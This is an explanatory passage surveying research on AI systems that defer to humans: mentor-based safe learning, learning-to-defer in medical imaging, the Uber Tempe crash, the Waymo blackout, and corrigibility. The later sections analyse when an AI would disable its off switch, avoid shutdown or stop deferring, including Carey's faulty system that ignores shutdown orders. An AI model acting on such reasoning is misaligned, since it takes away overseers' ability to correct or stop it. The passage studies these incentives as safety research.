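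The proof needs more sections than questions but fewer sections than steps. With only 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each and know every right action. With a million sections, each wrong step would carry a risk of at most 1 in 2 million, so even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of surviving. The result holds even if the agent knows L and the list of inputs in advance.

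### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar cases

The agent fails in this example because the right action can change in any number of places without following a rule. Plaut and colleagues' positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each input.

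Doctors who give a low dose below some cut-off reading and a high dose above it form a class with VC dimension 1. A single reading can get either dose, depending on the cut-off, but no such doctor would give the high dose for the lower of two readings and the low dose for the higher one.

A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the inputs are random enough. Otherwise, an adversary could place each new reading between the highest one known to need a low dose and the lowest one known to need a high dose, so the agent would always have to guess. The theorem rules this out by requiring that the probability of any group of inputs be at most a fixed multiple of what it would be if all inputs were equally likely. The theorem also holds when an adversary chooses the inputs if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

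The algorithm starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives them all the same weight. At each step, it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor as a routine check and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. If there is no routine check, it draws a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks up the action that policy recommends.
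3. It searches its stored questions for the nearest input for which the mentor chose the same action.
4. If even that input is farther away than a set distance, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
5. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

The third step uses only inputs with the same action because local generalization can't be used to infer the safety of an action that the mentor did not take for a similar input. If the mentor gave a low dose for a very similar reading, that is not evidence that a high dose would be safe.

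The routine checks and the distance rule limit different parts of the risk. Routine checks lower the weight of bad policies, which limits how often the recommended action differs from the mentor's. The distance rule limits the harm from each difference, because the agent never acts without a similar case. Together they give

regret ≤ L × (set distance) × (number of differences from the mentor).

### How quickly the risk falls

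Plaut and colleagues' upper bound on regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and their upper bound on the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The table applies these formulas to a run of a million steps (T = 1,000,000).

| | 1 input dimension | 10 input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance beyond which the agent asks | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Differences from the mentor | 100 | 2 |
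| Regret (added risk of catastrophe) | 1% | 52% |
| Questions | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Increase in steps needed to cut regret tenfold | 1,000 times | 10^21 times |

With ten dimensions, the agent still asks on 72% of steps, and its added risk could be as high as 52%, because the similar cases it relies on are too far away to be very informative. The same number of examples is spread much more thinly over a ten-dimensional space than along a line, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Reducing the rate of questions tenfold would take a million times as many steps with one dimension and 10^42 times as many with ten.

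These figures show how the limits scale and do not predict how a particular system would perform. The factors they leave out can be large. The logarithm of T alone is about 14 for a million steps, which would raise the 1% in the table to 14%. But the limits cover the worst case, and an agent may do much better on an ordinary problem.

The regret is also lower when the planned run is longer. For a longer run, the designer chooses a smaller distance at the start, and the agent asks more questions in total. The regret doesn't fall during the run, so an agent that has survived its first 1,000 steps is no safer than the table indicates.

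Plaut and colleagues show that stronger guarantees are possible for a simpler problem, in which there is only one input dimension and the right action changes at a limited number of points. A second algorithm divides the range into short intervals and asks the mentor once in each. If many inputs fall in one interval, it splits the interval in half and asks again where necessary. For doctors with a single cut-off, readings between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a run of a million steps, 50,000 questions are enough to limit the added risk to 4%, and 500,000 are enough to limit it to 0.04%.

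These guarantees include all constants and hold even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The run would have to last 400 million steps to bring the limit down to one in a million with the agent still asking on half the steps. A longer run lowers the total risk because the agent asks more questions about the same range of readings.

### What the guarantee means in practice

Plaut and colleagues' main claim is that if an agent could learn a class of policies when mistakes are harmless, it can also learn them when mistakes are irreparable, as long as it can ask for help and similar cases call for similar actions. They believe their algorithm is the first with a formal guarantee of avoiding catastrophe without using Bayesian inference. They describe the work as a small step towards practical guarantees.

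To use the algorithm, an engineer would need a short description of each situation that still includes everything relevant to safety. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, too many for the formulas above to give a useful limit. Compressing it to two or three would help only if it kept the details that matter for safety. In CoinRun, the agent's internal representation probably left out the coin, so a level with a moved coin could count as familiar under a distance based on that representation.

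*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* acknowledges that having perfect distances is comparable to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Its proofs also assume a mentor who answers immediately and always follows the same policy, but human reviewers can be slow or inconsistent.

### When actions change what comes next

The first model does not reward the agent for being useful. A surgical robot that never operates avoids fatal cuts but helps nobody. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* therefore adds a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent's actions now affect which state comes next, some states have no way out, and nobody resets the agent after a failure.

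The paper compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state. If the mentor goes to the good state in the two-action problem and the agent goes to the bad one, the agent's regret includes all the reward it loses afterwards. This avoids the flaw in the definition of asymptotic optimality, which would count the trapped agent as a success.

The proof reuses the earlier guarantee about avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them, and the guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. For example, one can define a catastrophe as failing to reach a chosen set of states. An agent that avoids all such catastrophes almost as well as the mentor must end up in much the same states.

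The difference in reward then comes partly from the agent being in worse states than the mentor and partly from its choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Both parts are small if the agent is good at avoiding catastrophe. If the total regret in the first model, measured as a sum of payoffs, is at most R, the agent loses at most (T + 1) × R in reward. With R at 1% and a million steps, that is no more than about 10,000 points out of a possible million.

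Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, both the loss of reward and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, each is about 32,000 with one input dimension and 534,000 with ten. The average loss per step goes to zero as runs get longer, but the total keeps growing. A total loss of 32,000 points may consist of many trivial losses, but it is also the average loss of an agent with a 3.2% chance of falling into a worthless state at the first step, if the mentor would have earned the full reward throughout.

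This result requires more assumptions than the first one. Local generalization must hold for the probabilities of moving to each new state, and the agent must be able to fully observe its current state. In the version based on the VC dimension, the environment must be random enough that no action leads to one particular state with near certainty. If actions have predictable results, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension instead.

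Plaut and his co-authors say this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Building the list of policies takes a lot of computation, and when there are many dimensions, the limits are hardly better than asking the mentor constantly. One remedy would be to start the agent with a set of examples, so that it would not have to learn about the whole space by asking questions.

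### Learning with nobody to ask

People sometimes learn caution from a bad but nonfatal experience. For example, someone who has had severe food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has to learn this way because it has no mentor.

The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. For each input, it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining earns zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for following the policy changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at a central point that represents the most familiar situation. If the agent abstains, it does not find out what would have happened, so it can learn only by acting.

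Liaw and Plaut first prove that an agent must consider how unfamiliar an input is before acting on it. Standard algorithms for such problems try every action at least once. Suppose the reward for acting is 1 − L × distance from the familiar point, and extremely distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Acting on the first input then has an infinite expected loss.

Caution does not help if every input is far from the familiar point. Suppose that in a run of a million steps, each input is a million units away and L is 1. Acting might earn 1 point every time, or it might lose 999,999 points at the first attempt. An agent that tries once may take that loss, and one that never tries may miss out on a million points, so no algorithm can guarantee a small average loss.

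Liaw and Plaut's algorithm handles cases between these extremes.

1. It draws a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T. For a million steps, the radius is 13.8.
2. It divides the region into small cubes. With one input dimension, these are intervals 0.01 wide.
3. It always abstains outside the region.
4. Inside the region, it acts and records the average reward in each cube. Once the evidence shows that acting in a cube does harm on average, it abstains there for the rest of the run.

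The agent is cautious about distant inputs but willing to experiment nearby. It acts in an untested cube without evidence that doing so is safe. The limit on how quickly rewards can change keeps a bad result there from being arbitrarily bad.

The average regret per step goes to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, but it may fall very slowly. If the share of inputs beyond a distance r is 1/r, the agent abstains on about 7% of inputs in a run of a million steps and about 4% in a run of a trillion. A separate limit on losses inside the region grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1). With one dimension, a million steps and all constants set to 1, this limit is 1.9 million points. An agent that always abstained would lose at most a million, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee for a run of that length.

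Learning without a mentor also requires stronger assumptions than asking for help. The inputs must be independent draws from one fixed source, whereas the algorithms with a mentor can handle inputs that depend on earlier events. The agent must know L and the amount of noise in the rewards. Abstaining must also always be safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway, for example.

Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is strictly irreparable. A loss of a million points ruins the average over a million steps but hardly affects it over a trillion. But a fatal accident does not become less serious when the system runs for longer. They suggest that future work could instead represent catastrophes as states that the agent can never escape.

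## What happens after the system defers

The theorems about mentors assume a mentor who answers at once and is almost always right. In practice, a deferred case may go to a tired radiologist, a remote operator with a long queue or a test driver who is looking at her phone. Deferring prevents harm only if that person decides well and nothing goes wrong while the system waits.

### Who is likelier to be right

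A system with a fixed threshold defers based only on its own confidence. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these melanomas, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

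Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every deferral. Madras and colleagues propose an alternative, learning to defer, which replaces that fixed penalty with the loss from the human's decision in each case. They prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the human's loss is the same in every case, for example because the human never errs.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. The system should defer if

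P(the model's best answer is right | case) ≤ P(the expert is right | case).

If consulting the expert has a cost, the designer subtracts it from the right-hand side. The invented figures below compare this rule with a fixed 80% threshold, for 100 cases of each kind.

| Kind of case | Model right | Doctor right | Who decides with an 80% threshold | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 95% | 90% | model | model |
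| Possible melanoma without pigment | 65% | 50% | doctor | model |
| Rash that the doctor knows well | 85% | 97% | model | doctor |

With the threshold, the doctor and the model together make 70 errors in the 300 cases. The doctor alone would make 63 and the model alone 55, so the combination is worse than either. Mozannar and Sontag's rule would reduce the number to 43.

To apply the rule, developers need records of the expert's past decisions. They can't judge the expert's reliability from the model's confidence, because the expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the results of a physical examination. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the network's possible answers, and during training they reward the network for choosing it in cases that the expert got right.

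A simple way to decide when to defer is to train one model to do the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail if the first model is too simple to handle every case. In their example, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups of patients. A model trained on its own to fit both groups does badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it leaves the larger group to the expert and becomes good at the smaller one. But if the expert is unavailable, the model has to decide cases that it never learned to handle.

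### A test on medical images

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested a related method called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). CoDoC uses only the diagnostic system's confidence score, so that it can work with commercial systems that hospitals cannot modify. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the system and the clinicians are right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians in the score ranges where they do better.

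The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. A tumour that everyone missed at first could count as an error if it was found during those 39 months. This was not possible in the German data, which helps explain why detection rates were lower in the English test.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
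| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Diagnostic system alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The first CoDoC setting would have reduced the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The second would have detected about 14 more cancers than the two radiologists did, but it would also have produced about 250 more false alarms. It would still have missed 29% of the cancers.

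CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, a group for which the diagnostic system gave many more false alarms than the radiologist. It did this without data on the women's ages, because the confidence scores alone contained enough information.

Deferring did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Dhaka, Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms for three of them but did not improve the two most accurate, which were already much better than the radiologists. To test whether another rule would have worked, the researchers trained a more flexible version directly on the test data. Even with this advantage, it hardly improved on the two systems, so no rule based on their confidence scores alone could have done much better. The radiologists did not decide these two systems' uncertain cases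 better than the systems did.

### How reviewers change

All of these results come from simulations based on decisions the radiologists had already made, so they do not show how the radiologists would perform after months of receiving only the cases a machine defers to them.

One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Hiding the system's answer until the reviewer has decided, as in Leibig's scheme, should reduce this effect.

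People may also lose skills that they no longer practise. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the drop. When a system handles most cases itself, people get little practice, and the cases they do receive are often the hardest.

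Frequent false alarms can also lead reviewers to approve deferred actions without checking them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so ignoring them was often reasonable. But if only five in 1,000 deferred actions are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time while missing every dangerous one.

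Fatigue also lowers the best threshold. If it raised the reviewer's error rate from 1% to 20% in the earlier 10,000-to-1 example, the best threshold would fall from about 99% to about 80%. Acting at 80% confidence would still be very dangerous, but no worse than asking her, so the designers would need a better reviewer or a safer fallback.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, although its automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, explains why the car still hit her.

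| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | assumed that it was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | switched between vehicle and unknown object | assumed that it was stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | assumed that it was stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | predicted that it would continue along the next lane |
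| 1.5 | unknown object, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle, fully in the car's path | recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle, fully in the car's path | sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore treated the woman as a new object after each change and never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing classifications were a sign that the system could not reliably identify her, but they did not cause it to slow down or warn the operator.

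Uber had limited how hard the system could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in just over two seconds at that speed. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car.

The system then spent one of those seconds on what Uber called action suppression, delaying braking while it checked whether the danger was real, or until the operator took over. Uber had introduced the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If a crash could no longer be avoided after the pause, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

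The operator therefore had to notice the danger, brake and steer, but she received no alert when the pause began. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to react. According to the NTSB, she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system in control. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it usually works.

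They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against this. The company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the videos of operators. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

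After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed it to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company also brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### When every car asks at once

In Tempe, one person was responsible for one car. Robotaxi companies instead use a small remote team to help a large fleet, which works as long as the cars need help at different times.

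Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and on average 1% of them, or ten cars, are requesting help at any moment. If the requests are independent, there will be more than 20 at once less than 0.2% of the time, so a team of 20 people is nearly always enough. But if a single event makes every car request help at once, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the team will need 25 minutes to reach the last car. By then the first cars may need help again at the next junction.

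This is roughly what happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo's cars stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the resulting spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was much smaller.

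According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the cars had performed well at first. Their requests overloaded the remote team only as the blackout continued into the evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote workers advise the cars but do not take control of them. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption was an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not appear to have failed.

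The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes to reach a representative, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. According to a summary by San Francisco's transportation authority, the SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Faster answers could have helped to clear the stranded cars.

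Accounts of the disruption differ. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Local News Matters reported that more than 1,500 cars had become inoperable, but Waymo gives no figure in its account. Waymo says it paused the service as city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie says he phoned the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads after hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles. The claim that remote requests caused the backlog comes mainly from Waymo, but the long waits the dispatchers describe are consistent with it.

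Waymo has since changed how its cars handle a large power cut. A manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now tell the whole fleet about the outage, so cars do not have to ask for help at dark signals. The company also says it can add remote workers as demand rises. City supervisors remained sceptical, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and one questioned whether the city should rely on operators in the Philippines during an emergency.

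The fleet-wide message suits the problem because one human decision replaces thousands of nearly identical answers, but a mistake in that decision would affect every car at once. The cars must handle dark signals safely without human confirmation, and the evidence that they can is limited. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings had led to a collision, the rule of three would support only a failure rate below about one in 2,300, and a human had confirmed some of those crossings. The message also helps only with events that Waymo has anticipated, and an earthquake or a widespread loss of mobile signal could disrupt the cars in a new way.

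Most research on learning to defer considers one case at a time, although this is changing. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems in which the available experts vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method that controls how much work each expert receives. Limiting the average workload would not have been enough in San Francisco, because the requests arrived at the same time.

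### When stopping is dangerous

Arizona's rules require driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a complete stop, if the automated system fails. But a stopped car can block an ambulance. In Tempe, continuing to drive while the system checked for a false alarm was dangerous, but sudden braking also has risks. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although sudden braking may not have caused all of these collisions.

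The danger of stopping also depends on how long it lasts. Let w be the waiting time and h the expected harm per minute of waiting. Adding this to Chow's rule, the system should act only if

(1 − p) × L < C + h × w,

where p is the probability that acting is safe, L is the loss if it is not, and C now covers all the other costs of deferring, including reviewer errors.

Suppose each minute a car waits at a junction carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a death, for instance by delaying an ambulance, and driving on carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. If C is negligible and an answer takes 20 seconds, the risk of waiting is 1 in 300,000, so waiting is the better choice. If the answer takes 53 minutes, the risk of waiting is about 1 in 1,900, more than five times the risk of driving on. The right decision therefore depends on how long the answer takes, even when the car's confidence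 is the same.

A designer could lower the threshold when the queue of deferred cases is long, which would let the system take more risks on its own. However, long queues tend to occur in unusual situations, when the system's confidence estimates are least reliable.

A better fallback avoids part of this dilemma. During the blackout, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park. A parked car can wait much longer without doing harm than one stopped in a junction. But pulling over is itself a driving task, and a car that cannot tell what is in front of it may also misjudge the space at the side of the road.

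## Uncertainty about human goals as a reason to defer

Deferral also fails if the system stops handing over its decisions. In most of the schemes described so far, designers impose the deferral rule. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, instead proposes building systems whose uncertainty about what people want gives them their own reason to accept correction.

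A system with a fixed goal, by contrast, has an incentive to avoid being switched off, because that would make it less likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is "dead". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of changing a system's goal, so the same incentive works against other corrections. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off.

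Russell instead proposes giving the system the goal of serving people's preferences without specifying exactly what those preferences are. If someone then reaches for the off switch, the system has evidence that its plan does not serve those preferences.

### Assistance games

The formal version of this idea is called an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines a version in which a human and a robot take turns acting. Both work towards the human's goal, which the robot does not know at first. The robot gives each possible goal a prior probability and uses Bayesian statistics to update these probabilities after every human action.

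Suppose the robot is helping someone build one of two equally likely shapes out of blocks. The person makes a move that they would make 80% of the time when building the first shape and 20% of the time when building the second. The probability of the first shape then rises from 50% to 80%. These percentages come from a model of how people behave, and if that model is wrong, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion.

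*AssistanceZero* (2025) names two advantages over the usual method of training on human feedback. The robot gains nothing by deceiving the person, because its reward depends on the true goal and not on the feedback, and it has a reason to ask questions. The paper shows that the approach can work in a version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps build a structure without knowing the design in advance. However, planning under uncertainty about goals takes a lot of computation, and earlier models of human behaviour could differ greatly from what people do.

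Developers would also have to give the system the goal of serving people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the proposal, objects that nobody knows how to train a neural network to have such a goal. Russell replied that this is a problem with deep learning, which future systems might combine with methods that are easier to program. Training can produce the wrong goal, as it did with the CoinRun agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

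### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a single decision by a robot that is uncertain how much an action is worth to a human. The robot has three options:

1. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch.
2. It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
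3. It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with 90% probability and −50 with 10% probability. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If the human knows which case it is and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The difference of 5 is the average loss that the human prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot believes the action could be either good or bad. Even when the robot is 99.9% confident that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.99 and acting is worth 9.94.

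The proof requires the human's decision to depend on whether the action is good. If the robot instead had a 50% chance of losing power at random, waiting would be worth only half of 4, or 2, and the robot would do better to prevent the power cut.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose a robot is 90% confident that an action is good, and the action gains 10 if it is good and loses 50 if it is bad. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Waiting for a human who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 6.2, so the robot should wait. If the human errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.4, so the robot should act at once.

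| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for one who errs 20% of the time | Wait for one who errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 7.98 | 5.97 |

At 90% confidence, an AI does better by waiting if the human errs less than about 36% of the time, but at 99.9% confidence that limit falls to about 0.5%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the human has limited rationality, the robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain.

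The robot therefore has a confidence threshold of its own. With a human who errs 20% of the time, it waits only if its confidence is below 95.2%. If the bad outcome were worth −100,000 instead of −50, the threshold would be 99.9975%. This threshold follows from the robot's estimates of the stakes and the human's reliability, not from a value the designers set, so a robot that underestimates either will stop deferring too soon.

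A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

They also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This human allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the human wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 0.7% of the time. At 90% confidence, waiting is worth about 6.5, so the robot defers. At 99.9%, waiting is worth only 7.3, so the robot acts, even though this human would almost certainly have stopped the bad action.

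Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful.

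### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether the human switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could give the robot a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide.

Suppose the robot could find out whether the action is good by studying the human's past choices. Disabling the switch, finding out, and acting only if the action is good would be worth 9, compared with 6.2 for waiting for a human who errs 20% of the time. The robot would then have a reason to disable the switch at only 90% confidence, because it expects to find out whether the action is good before acting.

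The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Russell and Yudkowsky debated several of the argument's five premises in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*.

1. The system defers because people know something about its goal that it does not. This follows from the off-switch game, in which waiting is useful only if the human's decision provides information.

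2. The system can learn what people know by observing them or asking them. Designers could try to prevent this by making the system treat human behaviour as uninformative. But it would then also treat the use of the off switch as uninformative, and would lose its reason to defer.

3. By its own standard, the system does better if it learns first and acts afterwards than if people switch it off. Suppose it thinks that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability, and that satisfying the right wish is worth 100. Guessing is worth 50 on average. If people would achieve 60 on their own, shutdown is better than guessing. But staying on, asking which they want, and then making it is worth nearly 100. Russell replies that staying on to observe is itself an action that people might object to, for instance because the system is blocking a railway line. The system should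 therefore propose it and leave the switch alone, unless it is certain what they will decide. This reply works if people decide correctly, but the example above shows that it can fail if they make mistakes. Another reply is that people would not have to carry on alone after a shutdown, because they could build a better version of the system. That makes shutdown more attractive, but the system would still have to expect the new version to do better than it could itself after learning more.

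4. At some point, the system will stop learning. Russell says that it could become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior had ruled out the true one, the same failure that can defeat a pessimistic guardrail. Yudkowsky answers that the system doesn't have to become certain. It will stop looking for evidence when more evidence is no longer worth the cost, and then do what is best on average across the remaining possibilities. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now.

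5. The goal that it ends up with may be wrong. If it is right, the system need not defer, because it is already doing what people want. Russell adds that if a slightly wrong goal still gave people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be much better off than if they relied on their own efforts. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, answers that this defence requires a learning procedure that is right in the limit, meaning that it arrives at the right goal when it has enough evidence. More evidence does not correct a bad procedure. If a system treats every cigarette that a smoker buys as proof of what the smoker really wants, it will become more and more confident that the smoker does not want to quit. Yudkowsky expects any procedure that anyone can currently specify to end up far from human values.

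The post concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a system could have a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. Russell's argument works if this is impossible, and Yudkowsky's works otherwise.

### A programming error that removes the incentive

An ordinary bug could produce such a model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the system considers both equally likely. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

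In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1. The system can learn θ from the human's orders, but it will choose the risky action whatever θ is. An order to shut down does not help either, because the system values shutdown at 0.

The error and the dangerous value of θ occur together in 5% of cases. A loss of 50 in those cases reduces the average result by 2.5. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

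Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem does not apply here because it assumes the system's beliefs about the reward are correct. The faulty system is uncertain about θ but certain of the formula. Carey compares several remedies.

| Design | What the faulty system does if told to shut down | Can the human achieve a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| No special shutdown code | ignores the order | no |
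| Code that forces it to obey | shuts down | yes, 0.9 |
| The same code, but the system can avoid the situation in which the switch works | avoids the switch | no |
| The same code, plus a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, but so does a system without the error | no, the average is 0 |
| The same code, plus compensation for the reward lost by shutting down, if avoiding the switch has a small cost | shuts down | yes |
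| The same compensation, if avoiding the switch brings a small benefit | avoids the switch | no |

Compensation is meant to make the system indifferent to shutdown. The last two rows show that even a small advantage in avoiding the switch is enough to remove this indifference. For example, the system might find another use for the switch's parts.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to damage or bypass the module. Carey considers such a design feasible but does not provide one.

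### How obedient a robot should be

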